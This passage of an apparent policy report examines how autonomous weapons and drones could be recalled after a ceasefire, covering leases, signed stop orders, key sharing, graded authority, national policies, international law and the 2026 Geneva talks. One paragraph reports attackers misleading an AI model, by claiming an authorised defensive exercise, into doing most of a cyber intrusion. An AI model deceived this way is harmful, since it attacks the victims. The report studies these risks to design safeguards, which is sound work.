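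The command's powers aren't settled. Vincent writes that creating it requires a law, whereas the National Law Review says the president can create it under existing authority but may need legislation for the budget and acquisition powers Hegseth wants. A Senate defence bill would create a similar command with its own budget line, though the final law may omit this provision. For now, most of the money for buying weapons is expected to stay with the services.

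The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and "deliver persistent combat power". The deadlines Vincent describes cover matters such as career fields, acquisition powers and the choice of a commander. If the new command supplies drones to units fighting under a regional commander, that commander would presumably issue any stop order. The new command could make the order easier to carry out by buying drones that have receivers and share stop procedures. If it also ran operations itself, the two headquarters would have to agree in advance on who could halt which drones.

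Officials and analysts also disagree about what the directive should cover. CSIS counts targeting software as an autonomous weapon and wants the official definition to include it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more limited update. The broader definition would help with recall, because reviewers would have to examine whether the software could stop assigning targets. But it could also subject a very large number of programs to a review meant for individual weapons, and officials might respond by granting more waivers.

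The Pentagon says publicly that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. But its targeting doctrine suggests that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could see AI determining what to hit in the future, but that people would need confidence that it would deliver violence only where they intended.

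### Britain and NATO consider loosening human control

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In an interview with the Financial Times in May 2026, Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said Britain must be able to take the human out of the process when necessary, because its adversaries wouldn't accept the same limits. The Greek news site in.gr reports that he was referring to exceptional cases and denied any conflict with official policy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets, and that other NATO countries were debating similar changes.

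Britain hasn't publicly abandoned its policy. According to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, Luke Pollard, a defence minister in the government that took office later in 2026, told Parliament that human involvement must remain part of using weapons that detect, select and engage targets. But "context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the American "appropriate", so Carns and Pollard could be describing the same policy.

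Carns's argument is about letting a weapon choose its targets when a person can't do so in time. It doesn't justify removing the receiver, because a drone that selects its own targets can still carry one. NATO governments could therefore relax the rule on target selection and keep a separate rule on recall, although the recall rule would give little protection on a heavily jammed front.

Britain plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. The article also describes anxiety in Westminster about "kill switches", because Britain depends on American technology and some politicians don't trust the United States. A British commander would want to be able to stop British drones without giving Washington the same power, so Britain would need to hold the stop codes itself and be able to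 check that nobody else had them.

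## Proposed designs for withdrawing a weapon's permission to fire

In the last example, a company kept launching drones after a ceasefire because jamming blocked its brigade's stop order. Higher command could have repeated the order until it got through, or given the company permission that expired unless somebody renewed it. Computer scientists have studied both methods for decades, mostly to keep computers on a network in agreement. Several researchers have recently proposed similar designs for weapons, but so far these exist only on paper and in simulation.

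### The two generals problem

Two divisions of an army are camped on hills overlooking a valley, with the enemy between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack unless certain that the other will too.

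General A sends a messenger to General B, proposing to attack at dawn. A can't tell whether the message arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Now B can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A would be in doubt again.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a short proof that no number of messages is enough to coordinate an attack between two generals, even if every message happens to arrive. Suppose a plan needed five delivered messages to work. The general who sends the fifth attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if the fifth message never comes, so four messages would have been enough. The same argument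 removes the fourth message, then the third, and so on down to none. But without any messages, one general would never have heard of the plan, so no such plan can exist.

Common knowledge of a plan means that both generals know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The generals lack this because each delivered message adds only one level. According to *Common knowledge revisited*, any correct protocol therefore guarantees that neither general ever attacks.

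### What the proof means for a stop order

Stopping is easier than attacking together, because a unit can stop as soon as it receives a ceasefire order, without knowing whether any other unit has received it. If the unit's acknowledgement reaches headquarters, headquarters knows that the order arrived. The unit can't tell whether its acknowledgement got through, but it doesn't need to. If no acknowledgement comes, headquarters can't tell whether the order or the reply was lost, so it should send the order again.

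The proof is a bigger problem for the ceasefire itself. If two enemies can communicate only over an unreliable channel, and each refuses to stop without certainty that the other will stop at the same moment, neither will ever stop. In the original puzzle this caution kept both armies safely on their hills, but here it would keep the war going. Real ceasefires are possible because each side accepts some risk and can usually tolerate a few late attacks.

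Commanders can also rely on what they all learned before they lost contact. Halpern and Moses point out that people can have common knowledge because they belong to the same group, as licensed drivers do about the meaning of a red light. If every commander learned before deployment that permission lasts four hours, headquarters knows when the last permission will run out, even without further contact.

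### Permission as a lease

Computer scientists call this kind of temporary permission a lease. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, designed it for workstations that keep local copies of files from a central server. In their example, a workstation gets a ten-second lease on a program. If it runs the program again five seconds later, it can use its copy without asking the server, because the server won't allow changes to the program during the lease unless the workstation approves them. Before installing a new version, the server asks every workstation with a lease to approve. If one doesn't answer, the server installs the new version once that lease runs out.

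A headquarters could give each unit a lease, which is permission to attack that expires after a set time. During the lease, the unit may attack without asking. To end the attacks, headquarters sends a stop order to every unit. If a unit doesn't answer, headquarters waits for its lease to expire.

Some existing arrangements are extreme versions of a lease. With a lease of zero length, crews must ask permission each time they want to fire, as Patriot crews had to do after the Air Force withdrew their authority to fire in 2003. A lease that never expires is ordinary delegation, which lasts until a stop order arrives. Gray and Cheriton describe a file system called Andrew that in effect used leases of this second kind. If the server lost contact with a workstation, other people could change a file while that workstation kept using the old version. The designers limited the damage by having workstations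 check for changes every ten minutes.

Short leases reduce the wait for an unreachable holder's permission to expire, but they need more renewals. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements from a programmer's workstation, ten-second leases kept total server traffic within 5% of its level under leases that never expired. An army would have to find its own best length, since each renewal may give away a transmitter's position. It could still copy their method of renewing many leases with one regular broadcast that omits any lease that should expire, so units under radio silence would only need to listen.

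Leases also depend on accurate clocks. A weapon whose clock runs slow may keep attacking after headquarters thinks its permission has expired, while a fast clock only makes it stop early. An enemy who can forge satellite signals can also forge the time they carry, so each weapon would need its own clock. Headquarters should allow a margin for clock error before telling the other side that the firing is over.

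Software must also check the permission at the right moment. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) describes how a system can approve an action, lose the permission behind it and carry out the action anyway, because the check and the action are separate steps. Suppose a drone's permission ends at 4 p.m. If its software checks only at 3:59, when it picks a target, the drone may still hit that target at 4:01. The paper proposes making the check and the action a single step. In a drone, this would mean checking the permission at the last moment when the attack can still be aborted.

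### Thirty-one units and a 30% chance of losing each message

Suppose a force has 31 units, as many as Iran has provincial commands, and each message to each unit has a 30% chance of getting lost. Assume for now that the losses are independent, so losing one message doesn't change the chance of losing another. A single stop order then has a 70% chance of reaching any given unit and about a 0.0016% chance (0.7³¹) of reaching all 31. On average, about nine units miss it.

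Repeating the order helps a great deal. A unit misses four attempts in a row with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.0081.

| Times headquarters sends the order | Chance that a given unit misses every attempt | Chance that all 31 units hear at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.000016 |
| 4 | 0.0081 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.00007 | 0.998 |

If headquarters repeats the order every minute, it can almost certainly stop the whole force in less than ten minutes, without any lease.

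Suppose headquarters sends a renewal every hour, and each renewal gives a unit permission to fire for four hours. A unit that misses four renewals in a row loses its permission. If headquarters sends its last renewal at noon and agrees to a ceasefire at 12:05, no unit has permission after 4 p.m. The attacks also end by then if each drone carries the same deadline. Otherwise, a drone launched at 3:59 could keep searching for targets after 4 p.m.

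The lease is much slower than repeating the stop order, and it sometimes disarms units by mistake. The chance that four given renewals all fail by accident is only 0.0081, but a force of 31 units would have about four accidental lapses a day, each lasting nearly an hour and a half on average. Headquarters could nearly eliminate these lapses by sending renewals every 15 minutes and keeping the four-hour limit. A unit would then lapse only after missing 16 renewals in a row, and the chance that 16 given renewals all fail is about four in a billion.

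### When the losses are not independent

In war, message losses are rarely independent, because a jammer that blocks the first message will probably block the second. The 30% is also a guess, and *A computer scientist looks at game theory* warns that in the situations the generals' puzzle stands for, it is often hard to say how likely a message is to get through.

Suppose each unit also has a 5% chance of being out of contact for the whole day. The chance that all 31 can receive the order is then 0.95³¹, or about 20%, and repeating the order doesn't raise it. The main reason to use leases is that a unit's authority lapses within four hours of the last renewal it received, even if it is cut off for good and never receives the stop order.

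The main drawback of a four-hour lease is that an enemy can disarm a unit by jamming it until the lease expires. Destroying headquarters' transmitters could disarm all 31 units, which would defeat one of the main purposes of distributed command. Nuclear bombers under positive control had the same weakness, since they turned back unless they received an order to attack. A longer lease makes jamming harder to exploit, but attacks can also continue for longer after a ceasefire.

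A force could reduce this drawback by letting its units' permission to attack lapse but not their right to defend themselves. Enemy jamming could then stop a unit's attacks but couldn't make it defenceless.

### Oktenli's authority check

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, proposes that a mechanism separate from the AI model running a weapon should check that the weapon has permission for an action before it can carry it out. The mechanism would preferably be anchored in hardware that the AI can't control. In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, he cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025. The attackers got an AI model to do most of the work of breaking into about thirty organisations by convincing it that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. A model that an enemy can mislead in this way shouldn't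 be the only check on its own actions.

In one proposed design, the weapon waits for a set time before a serious step, then aborts if nobody has approved it. How much the weapon may do alone depends on the stakes. It might move or collect sensor data by itself, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's approval. A Patriot in automatic mode did the opposite and fired unless an operator stopped it. If the supervisor is slow or the link is jammed, the proposed design leads to a missed attack instead of an unauthorised one. It suits a drone looking for trucks better than an air defence battery, which might fail to intercept an incoming missile while waiting for approval.

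Oktenli's second article for the Modern War Institute, published in August, is about how a weapon should regain permission to fire after losing it. Suppose a loitering munition, a drone that circles while it looks for a target, loses its data link and satellite navigation. Its software correctly withdraws permission to attack, but then the link returns for a few seconds. If one good signal restores full permission, an enemy can influence when the drone may fire by switching a jammer on and off. Short bursts of jamming can also be cheaper and harder to locate than a continuous signal.

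Oktenli proposes that permission should narrow at once and return slowly. Engineers use a similar method to stop a thermostat from switching constantly, so the heating might come on at 19 degrees and go off only at 21. A drone might lose permission after one failed check but regain it only after its sensors have worked properly for some time, a second source has confirmed the target or an operator has given new approval. Oktenli sets no standard recovery time, because a short-range defensive system facing a mass attack has different needs from a loitering munition near civilians. He also wants each approval to depend on the evidence that justified it, so that it lapses if the target track or the software version changes before the attack.

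One objection is that an enemy who knows the rule will jam continuously to create a safe area. Oktenli replies that enemies are already attacking these systems, and that leaving a weapon with full authority when its information is bad "converts uncertainty into permission". He suggests a minimum set of functions that a weapon keeps when jammed, which he calls a degraded-mode floor. A drone might lose permission to attack but still navigate, follow a target, relay data or go home. It might also keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree.

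If a jammed drone may follow a tank but not attack it, jamming still protects the tank. Letting the drone attack when its sensors agree would remove that protection, but it would also remove some of the protection after a ceasefire. A tank looks the same five minutes after a noon ceasefire as it did five minutes before, so a drone with excellent sensors could keep its permission to attack after higher command had agreed to stop. The drone would need a time limit on its authority as well as checks on its evidence. Restoring permission slowly would also help, because the drone could listen for a stop order once the link returned, before it was allowed to attack again.

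Oktenli argues that his approach is compatible with the US directive on autonomous weapons. He wants testers to plot a weapon's permissions while they jam it, including with short pulses, and check whether its authority comes back too early.

### Simulations of graded authority

Oktenli has tested related software in simulation. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, Oktenli's short proposal to DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency), describes a system that scores, from 0 to 1, how far a machine can trust its sensors. The score helps set which of four levels of authority the machine has. At the highest level, it can move at full speed. The next two levels limit it to 50% and 25% of full speed, and at 25% it also returns home. The lowest level disables its motors. The machine's score has to stay up for a while before it can regain a higher level.

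In 350 simulated runs across seven kinds of interference, this system's rate of unsafe actions was 3.4%, compared with 42.3% for a simple system with a single cut-off and 18.7% for Simplex, an older method of switching between controllers. The proposal defines an unsafe action as a command that exceeds the speed or turning rate allowed at the current level. A low rate therefore shows that the machine mostly kept to its movement limits, but not that a weapon would choose the right target or obey a stop order.

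As future work, Oktenli also proposes 75 runs with a real rover whose parts cost $484. There would be 15 runs in each of five situations, including a loss of communications. Oktenli would accept an unsafe rate in these physical tests up to three times the simulated rate. If the 3.4% figure were the baseline, a rate of just over 10% would pass. The proposal gives no results from these runs.

*Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (Oktenli, 2026) simulated a drone in a web browser, with 250 runs across five situations, including false satellite signals and loss of radio contact. The software changed the drone's level of authority in about 150 milliseconds of simulated time, but a real drone's computer and motors might take longer. If a real drone came close to that speed, it could easily react before an attack that was still seconds away, but it would first need a reason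 to stop.

No public field test appears to have measured how long a stop order takes to reach many separate units under jamming, or how often leases would disarm them by mistake. The 31-unit example is only arithmetic, so it can't supply either measurement.

### Advance control directives

A commander can also decide ahead of time what a weapon should do when nobody can reach it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) bases this idea on advance care directives, in which patients say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. The military version, an advance control directive, would govern an autonomous system for a specified period when people couldn't intervene.

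Under Devitt's proposal, commanders would write the directive after simulating possible situations with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow the simulation for fast systems, such as cyber defences, and speed it up for slow ones, such as undersea drones on long patrols. The directive would describe the weapon, the conditions in which it could work, the missions it could carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who was responsible for what. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records needed for a later review.

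If the Iranian unit that hit Duqm in March 2026 had no instructions about Oman, planning like this might have caught the omission.

Devitt admits that although advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, a lot of evidence shows that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and nobody can discuss every possible combination of illness and treatment beforehand. Devitt replies that designers can limit a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that a machine can't change its mind about the agreement. This makes it more predictable, but it also means that a weapon will keep following a directive that no longer fits the situation, where a doctor or relative might notice the problem.

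The analogy is also weak for recall. A patient's directive takes effect because the patient can no longer make decisions, but a general who loses contact with a drone still can, and may have just agreed to a ceasefire. Devitt's list of the directive's contents has no separate entry for cancelling it, although the safety procedures could cover this. An expiry time and a rule for what to do after each missed renewal would be useful additions.

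### Meaningful human command

Diplomats and researchers have argued for years about whether weapons should remain under "meaningful human control". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, define this as direct human oversight, with enough time and information to intervene. They think it is too restrictive for war because it depends on communications that an enemy can jam and slows down machines that armies buy partly for their speed. They prefer "meaningful human command", in which a commander sets the aim and the limits, and the machine works out how to achieve the aim.

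Devitt had already used the phrase, but for a system in which people specify a machine's permitted actions in detail beforehand. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command. A machine could even divide its mission and delegate the parts to other machines.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional robotic vehicle taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay hidden and to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about the detour during the trip and approves it. They treat this as good initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is, since waiting could have killed the patient.

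The same behaviour would be dangerous in an attack drone. If a drone may exceed its limits when nobody answers, jamming gives it more freedom just when higher command can't stop it. The commander's order in the story only required the vehicle to notify him, so the vehicle arguably followed the order as worded. An order to a weapon would have to specify which limits the weapon may exceed to complete its mission and which it may never exceed. An attack drone should never be allowed to exceed its limits on area, target type or expiry time.

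Recall is also harder when weapons can delegate to one another. If a drone passes part of its mission to three others, a stop order has to reach all four. The simplest protection is to let no permission outlast the one it came from. If the first drone may attack until 4 p.m., any permission it gives another drone must also end by 4 p.m.

Hepworth and colleagues emphasise that a person remains accountable under this approach, but accountability does little to help stop an attack. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study mainly of drone swarms in disaster relief, Longo (2026) warns that operators may stay formally responsible while losing any practical chance to interrupt the system.

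### Limits on irreversible actions

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes three measures that could make such limits more precise. One is an irreversibility budget, which scores each action from 0 to 1 by how hard it would be to undo. The system adds up the scores, and when the total reaches a limit set by the commander, it must pause until a person authorises it to continue.

The count works without a radio or an accurate clock. If each drone launch scores 1 and a unit has a budget of five, the unit can launch only five drones, even if it never receives another order. Thirty-one units out of contact could still make 155 launches, so the budget limits the damage without preventing it. Adding a four-hour lease would also limit how long the units could keep attacking.

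The synchronisation limit requires a machine to exchange status reports with its operator at set intervals. If it misses a checkpoint, it may take only reversible actions until contact returns. A surveillance drone could keep flying and watching, and an attack drone could do the same but couldn't strike. The limit is in effect a lease that covers only irreversible actions, and an enemy could exploit it by jamming, as with any other lease.

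The swarm coherence score is the share of machines that respond and behave consistently. If 25 of 31 machines did so, the score would be 0.81. Sahoo's alert for this score goes off only below 0.7, so the other six machines could keep attacking during a ceasefire without triggering it. The score may help manage a swarm, but during a recall, headquarters also needs to know which machines are missing and what they can still do.

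Sahoo illustrates the framework with eight surveillance drones that check in every 15 minutes. Each has a budget of 5, and together they have a budget of 25. These numbers don't come from an experiment. The shared limit is hard to enforce if the drones lose contact with one another, because none can count what the others have done. Their individual budgets add up to 40, so together they could exceed 25. To prevent this, the commander would have to divide the shared budget before launch, which would leave each drone with about 3.

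### Forged orders and stolen keys

Units need a way to reject forged stop orders. If every unit uses the same secret code, an enemy who captures one unit may be able to forge orders to all the others. Digital signatures avoid this problem. Headquarters signs each order with a private key, and units check it with a public key that can't create signatures, so capturing a drone doesn't enable the enemy to sign orders.

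An enemy could record a genuine stop order and send it again a week later, and its signature would still be valid. Somebody who wanted to wreck a ceasefire could do the same with an old renewal. Each order therefore needs a serial number and a validity period, and units must reject any order that has expired or that they have already received.

Orders signed with a stolen private key pass every check, so a thief could disarm units before an attack or keep renewing their permission to fire after a ceasefire. Headquarters could announce a replacement key, but the message might not reach every unit. Keys should therefore expire, as permissions do, so that a unit out of contact doesn't accept orders signed with a stolen one indefinitely.

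Armies could also use one key for stop orders and another for renewals. Somebody who stole the stop key could leave a force exposed but couldn't make it attack. More officers could then hold stop keys, which would make it more likely that at least one of those officers survived to end the fighting. But each extra holder is another person an enemy could capture or bribe. To limit the damage, a stop key might work only on units its holder commands, or halt attacks for only two hours unless a second officer confirmed the order.

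### Who holds the keys if the leaders are dead?

Permissive action links kept nuclear weapons locked if headquarters was destroyed before sending the code. Leases, which expire unless renewed, would have a similar effect on drones after a delay. If the only person who can renew permission is dead, the whole force loses its authority to fire within four hours. Giving every local commander a renewal key would let them all keep fighting, but each could then renew his own permission, so the lease would not limit any of them.

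A middle course is to divide the key among several officers. Suppose five officers each hold a share and any two can sign an order. If each has an even chance of surviving an attack, the chance that at least two survive is about 81%, compared with 50% for a single holder. A thief would need two shares to sign an order. The calculation assumes that one strike can't kill several officers, so they would have to stay in different places. The strikes on Iran's leaders on February 28, 2026, show that this assumption can fail.

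After a commander dies, the surviving officers may not know what permissions the commander had given. Gray and Cheriton solve a similar problem for a server that crashes and loses its list of leases. The server only needs to store the length of the longest lease it could have granted and wait that long after restarting before allowing changes. A new headquarters could do the same. If no permission ever lasts more than four hours, every old one will have expired four hours after the new leaders take over, even if all the records are lost. The new leaders must also make sure that nobody else is still sending renewals.

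Units that regain contact after a change of leadership may have been following old orders for hours. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) suggests a procedure for civilian computer systems in which a disconnected program keeps working within cautious limits. When it reconnects, the system checks the signatures on its changes and can quarantine them before accepting them. An army could adapt this by requiring a drone unit to report its launches and confirm who was in command before it regained permission to attack.

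### When two commanders disagree

A unit may receive two correctly signed orders, one to stop and one to continue. Obeying the more senior officer works only if the unit knows who is senior after a strike has killed several leaders. Obeying the order that arrives last is simple, but jamming may make the older order arrive last, so the unit would have to compare when each officer signed.

When one officer orders an offensive weapon to fire and another orders it to stop, a safer rule is that the stop order holds until somebody with authority over both settles the dispute. A mistaken halt may lose a battle, but it can be reversed sooner than a mistaken attack. This rule lets anyone with a stop key interrupt the war, which is another reason to limit how many units each key can stop and for how long.

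Numbering each change of leadership would also help. The original leaders might sign orders as leadership 1 and their successors as leadership 2. Once a unit had received a valid order from leadership 2, it would ignore any later orders from leadership 1, including those signed with a key taken from a dead commander. But two rivals could both claim to be leadership 2, and a signature shows only which key was used, not whether the person holding it had the right to give the order. If Iran's council and the Guards' leaders had both held valid keys in March 2026, missile crews would still have needed prewar instructions about whom to obey.

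## International law and the Geneva talks

Armies can choose whether to adopt coded keys and expiring permission, but international law already requires them to call off attacks on the wrong target and attacks that would harm too many civilians. That duty doesn't extend to a lawful attack that higher command has decided to stop, for example because of a ceasefire. In 2026 governments meeting in Geneva agreed on a set of possible rules for autonomous weapons, then failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

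### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or has special protection, as a hospital does. They must also do so if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States, Israel, Iran and Türkiye are not, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers a similar duty binding on every country as customary law. In the ICRC's version, attackers must do "everything feasible" to call off such an attack.

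Suppose a company commander launches a drone at 1 p.m. to search a valley for military trucks for two hours, and jamming cuts the link at 1:10. At 1:30 a scout reports that the trucks are full of evacuated civilians. The commander now knows the attack would be unlawful but can't stop it. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel or suspend such an attack applies only to people with the "authority and practical possibility" to do so. On that reading, the commander doesn't violate the duty by failing to stop the drone, but would break the law by sending another one after the same trucks.

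The more important legal question is then whether the launch at 1 p.m. was lawful. Article 57 also requires people who plan or decide on an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. If the company had a drone with a receiver that would probably have worked in the valley, choosing one without a receiver could be a breach. If jamming made every receiver useless, the commander might have had to choose a shorter search or a smaller area.

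The word "apparent" causes a further problem, because the duty to cancel applies only if somebody learns that the attack has become unlawful. The crew near Chasiv Yar in 2024 reportedly had no video from its ten drones, so it could hardly have learned anything from them. A crew that can't see what its drone is doing therefore has less of a duty to cancel than one that can. The duty to take precautions before launch is supposed to make up for this, but it depends on what the crew could have foreseen.

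A ceasefire alone doesn't trigger the duty to cancel an attack, because a tank is still a military target after the ceasefire begins, and destroying it may harm no civilians. The older rules on armistices are more relevant. Article 38 of the 1907 Hague Regulations requires the two sides to give notice of an armistice "in good time to the competent authorities and to the troops", and fighting must stop immediately after notification or on an agreed date. Under Article 40, a serious violation entitles the other side to end the armistice and, in an emergency, to resume fighting at once. These rules were written on the assumption that notifying the troops would stop the fighting. In 1907 that was mostly true of weapons other than mines.

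### Is an attack one launch or each strike?

The duty to cancel an attack lasts only until the attack ends. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", but doesn't specify whether a drone that strikes several targets in one flight has made one attack or several.

Suppose a drone searches for two hours and strikes three vehicles, taking 20 seconds each time to select one and hit it. The duty to cancel lasts two hours if the whole flight is one attack, but only one minute in total if each strike is a separate attack. A commander who could reach the drone between strikes would still have to prevent an unlawful strike, but under the general duty to take care to spare civilians.

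Counting each strike as a separate attack also makes the duty to verify targets harder to meet. The people who decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its target is military. When a drone hits three vehicles in one flight and has been out of contact for an hour before the third strike, it's hard to say who decided on that strike if it counts as a new attack. Drones that strike repeatedly without a communications link would therefore be very difficult to use lawfully. If the whole flight counts as one attack, the commander's decision at launch can cover all three vehicles.

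The United States told the Geneva experts in September 2026 that any use of these weapons is necessarily an attack. This fits the single-attack reading but leaves open whether one use can contain several attacks. Several NATO countries declared when they joined the protocol that they would weigh the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its separate parts. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol reports a general feeling that an attack takes place whenever a mine directly endangers someone. By analogy, a searching drone may be attacking for as long as it endangers people in its area.

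The most sensible answer is that the duty to cancel lasts until the weapon can no longer strike, since news that a target is civilian may come at any point in the flight. The duty to verify could still apply to each target. This answer's weakness is that "attack" then has slightly different meanings in two parts of the same article.

### When a commander or a state is responsible

Article 87 of the protocol requires states to make their commanders prevent and, where necessary, suppress and report violations by people under their command. Under Article 86, a superior may face criminal or disciplinary responsibility for a subordinate's violation if the superior knew of it, or had information that should have made it clear, and did not take all feasible measures to stop it.

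These articles apply to the crew, because a drone isn't a subordinate. If a company commander discovers that a crew has set its drone to attack every vehicle in a village, the commander must try to stop the drone, prevent further launches and report the crew. If the link is lost, the commander can't stop the drone but can still prevent further launches and report the crew. A commander who personally ordered the launch is responsible for that decision directly, not through the rules about subordinates.

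A division that loses contact with a company can feasibly do less, though it might still send a courier or broadcast the order on every frequency. What the division knew beforehand also counts. If it sent out crews with a record of attacking civilians, and expected jamming to last all day, it couldn't easily claim that it had no warning. But Articles 86 and 87 apply only to violations of the protocol and the Geneva Conventions. If a general forgets to pass on a ceasefire order and the company then attacks only tanks, he may break the ceasefire and his own country's military law without breaching either article.

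The state's own responsibility is broader. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on state responsibility, which courts often treat as a guide to customary law. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what one of its organs does in an official capacity "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". An army is an organ of the state, so a government can't escape responsibility by proving that a local commander ignored an order to stop. If an Iranian unit decided on its own to hit Oman in March 2026, Iran was still responsible for the attack.

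A government might instead argue that enemy jamming made it impossible to stop the attack. Article 23 allows a defence of force majeure, meaning an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible to comply. The defence fails if the state helped cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. An army that knowingly launches a drone with no receiver into a jammed area has arguably accepted the risk of being unable to recall it.

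International law is therefore fairly good at establishing who is liable for a late attack. It does less to ensure that the attack can be stopped, and new rules on autonomous weapons could help with that.

### What the Geneva experts agreed

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict particular weapons, including landmines. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, the convention's group of government experts worked on "elements of an instrument" for lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

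The group's draft of December 18, 2025, is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), named after the initials of the group and of the weapons. Its main clause on people was that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance with international law. It then listed measures that states "should" take, several of which bear on recall:

- Operate the weapons under "a responsible chain of command and control", with a human assessing the legal obligations.
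- Ensure that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements.
- Ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.
- Ensure that the weapon can be deactivated "in a timely manner and/or" has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

The words "and/or" mean that a weapon wouldn't need a receiver. A drone that destroyed itself after a two-hour search would satisfy the last measure even if nobody could contact it during that time. The draft also didn't define "timely". It required a responsible chain of command but didn't specify which commander could withdraw permission or what should happen if the chain broke.

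The experts adopted their final version by consensus in the early hours of September 5, 2026, which officially counted as September 4 because the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had stopped the clock. As quoted by the Greek news site InfoCom, the final version describes an autonomous weapon as one or more weapons that can together identify, select and engage a target with force, without human intervention. In the United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explains that the description covers systems based on what they can do, not what their designers intended. A weapon falls outside the description if people pick a specific target or group of targets, but is included if they pick only a category and the weapon chooses within it.

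The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia would therefore presumably count, since its operators reportedly gave it a set of target types, but a Ukrainian drone on terminal guidance wouldn't. Brazil warned that a weapon could escape the rules merely because someone had chosen its target, even if the circumstances of the attack were completely unknown. An example would be a drone that hunted one particular truck for an hour without a link, which would be as hard to recall as any other drone without one.

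### Control without a human attached

The longest argument was over human control. In March the US delegation rejected the term and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026). By September the chair was proposing "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer modified "control". The US delegate preferred this wording, arguing on September 1 that weapons have had automated controls for decades and that these carry out a human judgment made earlier (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). A timer that ends a drone's search would be such a control.

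The chair used the new word order when he presented the adopted text a week later, so it evidently survived. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated its understanding that the phrase created no new legal standard and didn't require constant direct human control. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, had also accepted that control needn't be constant or direct. Although the two sides disagree about much else, neither was insisting on a permanent link to every weapon.

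Türkiye also raised the problem of lost contact directly. On September 1 it objected to a change that would have extended the limit on self-modification beyond active operations. It argued that when communications fail, a weapon must keep enough autonomy to defend itself, navigate safely and complete its mission. Self-defense and navigation are compatible with recall, since a drone may need to avoid a missile on its way home, but completing a mission that higher command has called off is not. In its September 4 statement, Türkiye gave only self-protection and navigation as examples of what a weapon could still do within limits a person had already approved.

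The limits on time and area probably stayed in the text, but the limit on the number of engagements probably didn't. The chair proposed deleting the limit on engagements on September 1 because the text already limited the scale of an operation. Türkiye agreed, arguing that nobody could sensibly fix such a number in advance for several weapons working together. Stop Killer Robots replied that a system able to carry out unlimited engagements seemed neither lawful nor acceptable. In the United Nations transcript of September 3, the chair describes one of the measures, apparently this one, as essentially in line with the experts' 2023 report, which called for limits on target types, duration, area and scale.

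The campaigners had the better argument on this point. Even with the same search area and flight time, a drone allowed twelve strikes can do far more damage after a ceasefire than a drone allowed one. The number of strikes is also easy to limit without contacting the drone, through software or the supply of warheads.

The July draft still covered the chain of command and the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon, according to Human Rights Watch's statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) later listed what had been removed from the final version. The list included all references to design and development, ethics, predictability and reliability, but neither the chain of command nor the ability to deactivate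 or neutralise a weapon. Russia and the United States were among the countries that insisted on changes. The loss of the references to design matters most for recall, because engineers decide whether a drone has a receiver long before any commander launches it.

### The Political Declaration and the Red Cross

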